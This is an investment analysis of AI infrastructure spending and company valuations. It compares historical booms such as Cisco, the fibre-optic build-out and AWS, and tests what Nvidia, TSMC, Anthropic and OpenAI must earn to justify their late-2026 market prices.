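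Sceptics doubt that growth can continue at this pace once the early adopters have bought. The $812 billion forecast would require business spending to more than quadruple again in 2027, but spending among Ramp's customers had nearly stopped growing in October. Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* (2026) reports that some large companies, including Walmart and Uber, had scaled back their AI plans by June because of cost. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* finds that analysts' forecasts imply lower returns on AI capacity than on the companies' past investments, although the bank still considers the sector's prospects reasonable.

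Each new year of building also raises the amount users must pay. Analysts expect the four hyperscalers and Oracle to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). On the same assumptions, owners would then need about $1.7 trillion a year and users would have to pay about $2.9 trillion. To reach that in five years, user payments would have to grow 71% a year. This is slower than the growth Elliott thinks necessary, but it would have to continue long after the easiest customers had signed up.

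Builders can make the revenue target easier to reach by spending less. Shipp and Beale's weak cases show the danger of cutting back too late, since revenue growth can slow in a few months while equipment already ordered keeps arriving. According to Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, the hyperscalers expect their free cash flow to accelerate sharply in 2028 (Fernholz, 2026, *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*). That would require the 2026 and 2027 equipment to generate revenue on time and capex to grow more slowly.

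The sceptics' other main concern is chip replacement. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) estimates that a chip's revenue falls below its full economic cost in its fourth year. The estimate relies on H100 rents below $1 an hour in early 2026, but SemiAnalysis found one-year contracts at $2.00–2.70 at that time. The estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic about that generation. If it proved right about the chips bought in 2026, however, that year's spending would require revenue much closer to $470 billion than to $294 billion.

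Replacing old chips should cost less than buying them did, because each generation does more work per dollar. An owner might replace the $611 billion of equipment bought in 2026 with equally powerful equipment for a fraction of that sum. But cheaper equipment would bring down rents, and the owners of the 2026 equipment would still have $611 billion to recover.

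## Earlier investment booms and the persistence of profits

Forecasts for AI companies assume that high returns and fast growth will both last. Among thousands of companies since 1950, high returns have usually lasted much longer than fast growth.

### How quickly high returns fade

Most companies earn roughly what their investors require. *A long-term look at ROIC* (Jiang and Koller, 2006), a McKinsey study, covered about 7,000 American non-financial companies from 1963 to 2004. Their median return on invested capital (ROIC) averaged nearly 10%, in line with the cost of capital. The ranking of industries by ROIC barely changed over the four decades, but returns varied widely within industries. In software and services the median was 18%, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters of companies averaged 31 percentage points.

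Researchers disagree about how fast an exceptional return falls back toward the average. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000), estimated that American companies lost about 38% of the gap between their profitability and the average each year. In Mauboussin and Callahan's data for 1970 to 2024, the yearly loss averages about 20% across companies and 25% for semiconductor companies. *The Persistence of Corporate Profitability*, a chapter in a book on valuation, puts it at 10% for the average firm and 5% for firms with the most persistent profitability.

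Part of the disagreement comes from the measurement period. Mauboussin and Callahan found that year-to-year changes are noisy and overstate the fade, so they based their rates on five-year changes. The table applies each rate to Nvidia's estimated ROIC of 166%, using the semiconductor industry's 20% as the average.

| Yearly fade | Share of the gap left after five years | Nvidia's ROIC after five years |
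|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 106% |
| 25% | 24% | 55% |
| 38% | 9% | 33% |

Every result is well above any plausible cost of capital, but a company can keep an excellent ROIC and still lose most of its profit. If Nvidia's ROIC fell to 55% and it still earned $3 of revenue per dollar of capital, its after-tax operating margin would fall from about 55% to 18%. The calculation also extrapolates beyond most of the evidence, since few companies have ever had a ROIC near 166%. Fama and French found that profitability moves back toward the average faster the further it is from it.

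Some evidence points to a slower fade. According to absolutetoal's *ROIC Persistence*, a study by Mauboussin followed 1,000 non-financial companies from 1997 to 2006 and found that 41% of those in the top fifth by ROIC were still there nine years later, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Large companies have also kept high returns longer than small ones since the mid-1980s. Nvidia has been an exception to one well-known fade model, UBS HOLT, which measures the cash a company earns on its investment. According to The Information's *Nvidia Worth $22 Trillion?*, that return was 73% at Nvidia, against 6% for the average company, and it kept rising when the model predicted a fall.

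Gross profit fades more slowly than ROIC. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) reports gross profit divided by total assets for the world's 1,000 largest companies from 1950 to 2015, excluding banks and utilities. The correlation between this ratio and its value five years later was 0.82, where 1 means no fade and 0 means complete fade. In information technology, the correlation was 0.63 for this ratio and 0.33 for ROIC. Nvidia's gross margin is therefore likely to hold up better than its ROIC.

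### How often large companies keep growing

Sales growth is much less persistent. In the same study, its correlation from one five-year period to the next was 0.19. The table covers companies with sales above $50 billion in 2015 dollars, and the same company can appear in it many times.

| Growth after inflation | One year | Three years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods in the sample | 2,484 | 2,152 | 1,810 | 1,099 |
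| Above 20% a year | 222 | 59 | 17 | 0 |
| Above 45% a year | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median growth | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Nvidia's growth already has no precedent in this sample. Its revenue was $60.9 billion in the year to January 2024, and its guidance implies about $424 billion for the year to January 2027, or growth of 91% a year for three years. The historical record therefore doesn't limit what can happen, but it is still a reason for caution about later years because Nvidia is now so large. Tunguz calculated in August that only five companies in the world had more revenue than the annual rate implied by Nvidia's guidance, and that those five were growing between −3% and 14% a year. If Nvidia reached its forecast of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028 and then grew 20% a year for five years, its customers would be paying it $1.8 trillion a year.

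The labs' revenue forecasts are also unprecedented. OpenAI projected in 2025 that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) found no American company that had grown so fast in 18,897 five-year periods starting from sales of $2–5 billion. Oracle's forecast that its cloud revenue would grow 75% a year, to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, had no precedent either.

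They recommend starting from the historical rate and adjusting it as results arrive. OpenAI's results since then have made its target much more plausible. From a run-rate of about $50 billion, it needs to grow roughly 43% a year for three years. But in the 2016 study, companies with sales above $25 billion grew more than 40% a year in only 22 of 5,197 three-year periods, and OpenAI's revenue was flat in late 2026. According to Morgan Stanley's summary of a follow-up report, most of the fastest-growing companies in history achieved that growth through acquisitions.

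Builders also have to finish on time. Mauboussin and Callahan cite economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects, only 8.5% of which finished both on budget and on schedule. Data centres may do better because builders repeat the same modular designs.

### How much of an innovation's value its inventor keeps

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to customers.

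Nordhaus's method relies on how prices respond when an idea cuts the cost of making something. Prices stay the same if the innovator keeps the whole saving as profit, and fall by the full saving if rivals copy the idea at once. He compared productivity, prices and profits in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

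Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 a year forever. At a 10% discount rate, those savings are worth $1,000. The innovator's extra profit starts at $7 a year and fades by 20% a year, so it is worth $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23, which is 2.3% of the value of the savings.

By the same arithmetic, Nvidia looks very unusual. In the October 2026 quarter, its after-tax operating profit, less a 10% charge for capital, ran at about $241 billion a year. If that were the usual 7% of the gain, AI computing would already be worth about $3.4 trillion a year to the economy, or more than a tenth of American output. Users were paying only about $200 billion a year for AI. Nvidia is therefore probably keeping far more than the usual share, and its customers are paying mostly for gains they expect later.

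The 2% figure is an imperfect forecast because it is an average over the whole economy, including many small improvements that anyone could copy, and because the 20% fade is a judgement. It also counts only profit above a normal return, so investors can recover their money even when innovators keep 2%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) made estimates for individual industries, where some innovators might have kept much more, and again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

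### Cisco, 1998–2003

Cisco sold most of the routers and switches that directed internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the world's most valuable company. Its financial years end in July, and the share prices below are adjusted for later splits.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 8.5 | 12.2 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
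| Gross margin | 66% | 65% | 64% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Net profit, $ billion | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Share price, end of July | $16 | $31 | $65 | $19 | $13 | $19 |

Cisco's gross margin recovered within a year and by 2003 was higher than during the boom. Its growth took several years to return, and revenue did not pass its 2001 level until 2005. An investor would expect this pattern from the statistics above.

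Cisco's shareholders lost far more than the business did. The shares peaked at a close of about $80 in March 2000, roughly 200 times the company's profit per share for that financial year, and fell 89% by October 2002. Net profit was a third higher in 2003 than in 2000, but the shares were worth less than a third of their July 2000 price. They did not close above the March 2000 peak until December 2025.

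Cisco's revenue fell most sharply in the three months to April 2001, dropping 30% from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion. During the shortage of 2000, Cisco had promised to buy parts based on its customers' orders, but some customers had placed the same order with several suppliers. When demand collapsed, Cisco wrote off about $2.25 billion of surplus inventory, a tenth of its revenue for the year. These purchase commitments are the closest parallel between Cisco and Nvidia, which has $390 billion of supply commitments.

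Cisco's and Nvidia's customers differ more. Many of Cisco's were young telecom and internet companies that had to keep raising money, and they stopped ordering when investors stopped paying. Hyperscalers, Nvidia's largest customers, can use profits from their older businesses to keep buying through a fall in share prices, though capex already takes most of their operating cash flow. The labs and neoclouds are more like Cisco's customers.

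### The fibre-optic build-out

By common estimates, American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, and borrowed most of it. They spent much of the money on long-distance fibre-optic cable.

The builders badly overestimated demand. WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over four years, traffic would grow 25,000-fold at WorldCom's rate and 16-fold at the rate they found. New equipment also let each fibre carry many more signals, so capacity rose even where nobody laid new cable. Analysts estimated in 2001 that less than 5% of the installed fibre was in use.

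William Norton, who tracked what internet providers paid for capacity, put the price of one megabit per second at $1,200 a month in 1998, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. That is a fall of about 37% a year, close to the 40% annual fall in chip rents that the 2026 five-year contracts imply.

Shareholders in the companies that built the networks lost nearly everything. Global Crossing, which built an undersea and long-distance network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with reported assets of $22.4 billion and debts of $12.4 billion. Investors led by the Singaporean company ST Telemedia agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of it, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. Global Crossing was still making losses in 2010, so the network was not a bargain even at that price.

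Suppliers did badly too. Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, saw its sales fall from $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2002 and its gross margin from about 42% to about 20%. Lucent, which made telecom equipment, had agreed by September 2000 to lend customers up to $8.1 billion, about a quarter of its annual revenue, and some of those customers failed. Companies that needed cheap capacity benefited, as did their users. Google bought unused fibre in the mid-2000s, and Netflix benefited later.

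The telecom boom is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because both involve heavy spending and supplier finance. American telecom companies' annual capex was a little over 1% of national output by 2000. The four largest hyperscalers' 2026 capex is more than 2%, though they spend some of it abroad.

The biggest difference in AI's favour is that more of its capacity has been used. Most fibre had no customer when it was laid, while AI chips had waiting lists for most of 2026. Fibre's advantage was its long life. Cable laid in 1999 could still carry video in 2015, so the economy eventually benefited from the investment. By contrast, about two thirds of AI investment buys equipment that may earn little after six years. If demand arrived five years late, a buyer at a bankruptcy sale would get useful buildings and power connections, but mostly obsolete chips.

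### The cloud build-out of the 2010s

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is the best counterexample, because it bought short-lived equipment in a growing market and earned high returns.

| AWS, $ billion | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 35.0 |
| Operating profit | 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Operating margin | 10% | 25% | 28% | 26% |

AWS's ROIC was about 31% in 2018 and 28% in 2019, assuming a 21% tax rate and counting its assets at the start of each year as invested capital. Amazon had cut AWS's prices dozens of times by then, so customers gained as well. AWS could still earn a high return because the cost of computing was falling too. In 2014, during a price war with Google and Microsoft, AWS's margin was only 10%, so a poor return early in a build-out is weak evidence that the investment has failed.

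Intel supplied most of the processors. Its gross margin was between 59% and 65% in every year from 2010 to 2019, and its data centre division made an operating profit of $11.5 billion on revenue of $23.0 billion in 2018. By 2024 its gross margin was about 33%. Intel had fallen behind in manufacturing, AMD had taken many of its customers, Amazon had designed its own processors and spending had moved to AI chips. Its customers' capex rose throughout, so a supplier can keep a high margin for a decade and then lose it without a crash in investment.

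As with the cloud, demand for AI is growing quickly, the equipment has a short life and the largest builders are the same companies. However, cloud companies could grow by taking over computing budgets that businesses already had. AI companies need customers to spend new money, much of it from savings on wages, so their revenue is harder to predict.

Amazon also built much more cautiously in 2019, when AWS spent $13.1 billion on property and equipment, or 37% of its revenue. Amazon's capex over the twelve months to September 2026 was $211 billion, and AWS's revenue run-rate was $184 billion. Even if AWS accounted for only three quarters of the capex, its spending was 86% of that run-rate. Hyperscalers have the cash flow that the cloud builders had, but they are now building so far ahead of revenue that overestimating demand would cost them much more than in 2019. Neoclouds that borrow against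 a few contracts lack that cash flow and have little room for error, so they are closer to Global Crossing.

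## What share prices assume

An investor can test a share price by working out what a company must earn for its shares to return 10% a year. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A 10% return therefore gives investors only about five percentage points a year more than the bonds for the risk of owning AI shares.

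The quickest version of the test covers the five years to late 2031:

1. Multiply the company's market value by 1.61, because 10% a year for five years adds 61%.
2. Divide by 20, assuming that investors in 2031 will pay 20 times a year's profit.
3. For a lab, divide by a net margin (profit after all costs and tax, as a share of revenue) of 25%, which gives the revenue it needs.

The multiple of 20 is generous. At a 10% cost of capital, a company whose profits never grow is worth ten times earnings. One with a 40% ROIC is worth 20 times earnings only if its profits grow almost 6% a year forever.

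| | Market value, $ trillion | Profit needed in 2031, $ billion | Revenue needed in 2031, $ billion | Growth needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 4 December, about $139 a share | 3.36 | 271 | | 1% (profit) |
| Anthropic, 19 November, about $97 | 1.75 | 141 | 564 | 48% (revenue) |
| Anthropic, 4 December, about $120 | 2.17 | 175 | 699 | 54% (revenue) |
| OpenAI, last funding value | 0.85 | 69 | 274 | 41% (revenue) |
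| OpenAI, round under way in December | 1.25 | 101 | 403 | 52% (revenue) |

Growth is measured from Nvidia's latest quarterly profit multiplied by four ($261 billion) and from run-rate revenue of $80 billion at Anthropic and $50 billion at OpenAI. The table leaves out dividends, share purchases and the issue of new shares.

### Nvidia

Nvidia's shares were down 7.3% at $139.58 around noon on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Slide 8% as It Is Expected to Miss Its 10-Q*). They closed down 7.8%, which puts the closing price near $139. Nvidia's profit of $2.70 a share in the October quarter implies about 24.2 billion shares.

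Jeremy Phillips ran a similar test in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (2026), using the 20 November price of $125.53. He found that Nvidia's profit had to grow only 7.9% in total over five years, and concluded that investors thought its growth was nearly over. This result depends heavily on the assumption that investors will pay 20 times earnings in 2031. If they pay only ten times, Nvidia needs a profit of $541 billion to justify the December price, or growth of 16% a year.

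A discounted cash flow valuation doesn't require guessing a multiple. If profit stayed at $261 billion forever, Nvidia would be worth $2.6 trillion at a 10% cost of capital, 22% less than its market value. To justify that market value, profit would have to grow, but only by 29% if it then stayed at that level.

If Nvidia met its own forecast, it would earn more than that within a year or so. Revenue of $740 billion in fiscal 2028 (the year to January 2028), at a slightly lower margin than today's, would mean a profit of about $400 billion. In early November, before Nvidia raised its forecast, analysts expected about $385 billion. If Nvidia keeps $90 billion of the $400 billion to cover extra inventory and customers' unpaid bills, and its owners receive the rest, its value then depends on what happens after January 2028.

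| After fiscal 2028 | Value today, $ trillion | Compared with market value |
|---|---|---|
| Profit stays at $400 billion | 3.9 | +17% |
| Profit falls 30%, as after a 20% price cut, then stays level | 2.8 | −16% |
| Surplus profit fades 5% a year | 2.7 | −21% |
| Surplus profit fades 10% a year | 2.0 | −39% |
| Surplus profit fades 20% a year | 1.4 | −58% |

Nvidia's profit could fall 15% from its fiscal 2028 level, to about $340 billion, and shareholders would still earn 10% a year if it stayed there. But they would earn that return only if surplus profit faded by less than 2% a year. If Nvidia's ROIC advantage shrank by 10% a year, the company would have to grow about 9% a year to compensate. At the semiconductor industry's average fade of 25%, it would have to grow about 31% a year, which no company of its size has kept up for long. Whether the shares look cheap therefore depends on how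 quickly an investor expects the surplus profit to fade.

*NVIDIA Is Shockingly Cheap Right Now* (Jadeja, 2026) values NVIDIA's shares in 2031 at $280 in a base case, $474 in a favourable case and $200 in an unfavourable one. The unfavourable case is still a 32% gain from the starting price of $151.72, so it is a weak stress test. The article also puts the shares at about eight times expected earnings, but its earnings forecast of $15.33 a share gives nearly ten.

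Duprey (2026), in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*, argued in early November that Nvidia's profit forecasts were fragile because they depended on customers' financing. Duprey also counted $108.5 billion of guarantees that Nvidia had given for other companies' obligations. A 30% cut to expected profit would have raised the multiple from 13 to about 18 at the share price then of $186.64. The shares have since fallen by about a quarter, so investors have already allowed for most of a cut that size, even though Nvidia's results beat its forecast.

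Analysts' price targets give little independent evidence. The average target fell 27%, from $327 in early November to $239 in early December, almost matching the fall in the shares.

The profit figure is also less certain than it was. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for filing its quarterly report and disclosed "material weaknesses" in its controls, meaning flaws serious enough to let an error into its accounts. The company said senior leaders had "failed to set an appropriate tone", according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Critics say up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue came from demand linked to China, according to *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Testimony* (Tangermann, 2026). Losing that much revenue, with no cut in overheads, would reduce operating profit by about 22%. The shares would then cost 16 or 17 times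 earnings instead of 13.

### TSMC

The table applies the same test to a range of TSMC share prices. It starts from 2025 after-tax operating profit of NT$1,626 billion and assumes about 25.9 billion shares, a 10% return and 20 times earnings in 2031.

| Share price | Market value, NT$ trillion | Profit growth needed a year, 2025–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| NT$1,000 | 25.9 | 4% |
| NT$1,500 | 38.9 | 12% |
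| NT$2,000 | 51.9 | 17% |
| NT$2,500 | 64.8 | 21% |

Any growth TSMC achieved in 2026 counts towards these rates. To grow 17% a year, TSMC would also have to put about 30% of its profit into new factories. If its profit stayed at the 2025 level forever, the shares would be worth about NT$627 each, so an investor who pays more than that is paying for expected growth.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70–78. Anthropic and some of its shareholders then sold 1.127 billion at $83, for $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and TSMC's investment arm, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. In August, some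 of its backers had expected $2 trillion or more, Gerut (2026) reported.

*Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first trading day and ended the day at about $1.75 trillion. The shares then fell to about $82 within a week, rose above $110 on 1 December and traded about 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

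Shareholders who bought at the end of the first day need Anthropic to be worth $2.8 trillion in late 2031 to earn 10% a year. At 20 times earnings and a 25% net margin, that requires revenue of $564 billion, or growth of 48% a year. At the 4 December price, it requires revenue of about $700 billion, or growth of 54% a year. No company with sales above $50 billion grew that fast for even three years between 1950 and 2015.

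Anthropic expected revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). That is slightly ahead of what the price requires, because growth of 54% a year would bring run-rate revenue to $190 billion only in late 2028. Revenue would then have to grow about 46% a year for three more years.

The 25% net margin, equivalent to about 32% before tax, looks more achievable than the growth. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and about a third on other costs, excluding donations. If those other costs fell to 15% of revenue as it grew, Anthropic could spend 53 cents of each dollar on compute and still reach the target. But with revenue of $700 billion, that would be $371 billion a year, more than nine times its current compute bill.

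These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what the shares would be worth today if Anthropic reached $700 billion of revenue, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Change | Value today, $ trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17 |
| Net margin of 35% | 3.04 |
| Net margin of 15% | 1.30 |
| Required return of 12% | 1.98 |
| Growth of 54% ends a year early, in late 2030 | 1.41 |
| Profit stops growing in 2031, so buyers pay ten times earnings | 1.09 |

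PitchBook used stricter assumptions in June, when investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. It required a 12% return and assumed that free cash flow would grow 3% a year after 2030, which makes the company worth about 11 times its free cash flow. On that basis, justifying the $965 billion valuation required gross margins of 40–50%, free cash flow of $120–135 billion in 2030 and revenue of $345–450 billion. Run-rate revenue was then about $50 billion, so it had to grow 62–73% a year.

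PitchBook's favourable case, with a gross margin of at least 55%, valued Anthropic at $1.15–1.65 trillion. Its unfavourable case, with a margin below 35%, gave $180–290 billion. Anthropic is now worth more than the top of the favourable range. Scaling PitchBook's method up to the December price gives a required revenue of about $780 billion to $1 trillion in 2030. Anthropic's run-rate has grown by about 70% since the estimate. Its margin in the third quarter was 42% on PitchBook's broad measure, which subtracts all compute. That is still closer to the 35% threshold than to the 55% one.

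Harrison Rolfes, who wrote the PitchBook note, later told Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic would need a gross margin of about 70% to meet its compute commitments. On the broad measure, that means $3.33 of revenue per dollar of compute, almost twice the third-quarter figure of $1.72. The 70% requirement seems too strict, since a 25% net margin is possible with about $1.90 of revenue per dollar of compute.

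ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warns that open-source rivals, a price war and finance chiefs' doubts about their returns could all prevent Anthropic from reaching its revenue targets. Comparing Anthropic with other highly valued companies gives a more favourable view. In August, Palantir's shares cost 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX's and Cloudflare's cost 41.6 times, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. If Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is about $53 billion, its December price is about 41 times that. The comparison shows only that investors were paying similar multiples of revenue elsewhere, and all of those prices could be too high.

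The public offering covered only about 6% of Anthropic's shares. A small number of buyers and sellers therefore sets the price for the whole company, and that price is likely to swing more than it would if most of the shares traded.

### OpenAI

A few large investors negotiate OpenAI's valuation with the company, so it changes less often than a share price. PitchBook put it at $852 billion in June. The funding round under way in December would value the company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*).

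A valuation of $852 billion requires OpenAI's revenue to grow 41% a year to $274 billion. At that rate, revenue would be about $140 billion in late 2029, close to the $145 billion that OpenAI forecast in 2025 for that year. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, revenue would have to reach $175 billion by then, well above the forecast.

The profit margin is a bigger problem. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes, or about $13.6 billion. To reach a 25% net margin, OpenAI would have to cut its spending from about $2.40 per dollar of revenue to less than 70 cents. Accounting differences make the comparison with Anthropic inexact, but a loss that large is far from a 25% margin on any definition. Even at that margin, OpenAI would be worth only $125 billion if its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year forever.

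OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini. At that rate, its cash would last about three years. Selling more shares would then dilute current shareholders, who would need even faster growth.

In December, investors valued Anthropic at 27 times its run-rate revenue, similar to the 25 times implied by OpenAI's target valuation. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew 14% in October while OpenAI's did not grow, which probably helps explain why OpenAI was struggling to finish its funding round.

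The labs' valuations can also be checked against Nvidia's. The two labs would need combined revenue of about $1.1 trillion a year to justify their December valuations. If they spent 53% of that on compute, and half of the compute money went to Nvidia, Nvidia would receive about $290 billion. To earn a lasting profit of $340 billion, Nvidia needs revenue of roughly $630 billion. More than half of that would have to come from other buyers, such as hyperscalers improving their own products.

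### The falls of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares fell with the rest of the chip industry in October and early November, then fell further for reasons specific to the company. The last column of the table shows the yearly profit that Nvidia would have to earn after fiscal 2028 to give buyers a 10% return. The calculation uses the earlier assumptions, including a $400 billion profit in fiscal 2028.

| Date | Share price | News | Lasting profit needed, $ billion |
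|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about $241 | Record high | 611 |
| 6 November | $187 | Broad sell-off in chip shares | 466 |
| 20 November | $126 | Huang's resignation, report of an accounting inquiry | 303 |
| Early December | $152 | Huang's return as chief executive | 373 |
| 4 December | about $139 | Senate hearing, late filing, OpenAI's flat revenue | 338 |

Nvidia announced record results and raised its forecast on 17 November, between the second and third dates. The news that moved its shares in the second half of November was mostly about the company's management. Huang resigned on 11 November, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. According to Tangermann, the shares recovered after President Trump intervened and the board reinstated Huang. On 3 December senators questioned Huang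 about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China.

Anthropic's shares also fell on 20 November, according to the Associated Press's *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026), so investors had doubts about more than Nvidia's management.

On 4 December investors also learned from a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* lists most of that day's market moves.

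| Company or index | Change on 4 December |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% |
| Nebius, a neocloud | −11.5% |
| Oracle | −9.5% |
| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Anthropic | +4.1% |

CoreWeave and Oracle, which both have large contracts with OpenAI, fell further than Nvidia, even though Nvidia's late filing had nothing to do with them. That suggests the OpenAI report caused much of the decline. Anthropic's rise suggests that investors thought OpenAI was losing customers to its rivals. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, called it a shift in demand rather than a collapse.

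Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the falls in AI shares to worry about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the money spent on chips and data centres. Interest rates were not the cause, because the ten-year bond yield fell that day, which normally helps share prices. The article also reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

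### What a price change reveals

Investors became less willing to pay for Nvidia's profits between 6 October and 4 December, but the fall in its share price does not reveal why. They may have cut their estimate of its lasting profit from $611 billion a year to $338 billion. Or they may still have expected $400 billion a year but wanted a higher return for the risk. On that forecast, the fall in price would match a rise in the required return from 6.8% to 11.6% a year. Doubts about Nvidia's accounts and leadership could have raised the required return without changing anyone's forecast of chip sales.

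Share prices can also move for reasons that have little to do with the business. Anthropic's market value rose from about $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion between 24 November and 4 December, which raised the 2031 revenue needed to justify it from about $480 billion to $700 billion. Anthropic published no new accounts in that time. Part of the rise came while an index added the shares, and funds that follow an index must buy its shares whatever the price.

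Investors can be well informed and still be wrong to change their minds. Those who bought Nvidia shares in October and those who sold in December could both point to record sales, but they disagreed mostly about profits after January 2028. Nvidia's results for the year to January 2029 will be the first good test. A profit well above $340 billion would suggest that the December sellers were too pessimistic, and one well below it would suggest that even the December price was too high.

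### Which prices depend most on lasting margins

The same price cut takes a larger share of profit from a company with a low margin than from one with a high margin. The first three rows show this effect for Nvidia's October 2026 quarter, TSMC's 2025 results and the margin that Anthropic needs in 2031, assuming costs don't change. The last row assumes that each company stops growing, and compares a surplus profit that fades 20% a year with one that lasts for ever.

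| | Nvidia | TSMC | Anthropic, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 67% | 51% | 32% |
| Profit lost if prices fall 10% | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| Profit lost if prices fall 20% | 30% | 39% | 63% |
| Value lost if surplus profit fades | 63% | 55% | 67% |

TSMC would lose the least if profits faded because it has the most capital behind its profit. If Nvidia's current profit lasted, it would cover 78% of the company's market value at a 10% cost of capital. On the same basis, Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit before donations, taxed and annualized, would cover about 2% of its value.

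A lab's shareholders therefore depend on fast growth, a margin the lab has not yet reached, and buyers in 2031 who believe that margin will last. Anthropic's average price fell 3.4% in the third quarter. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 13% lower after a year, and only cheaper computing could offset the drop.
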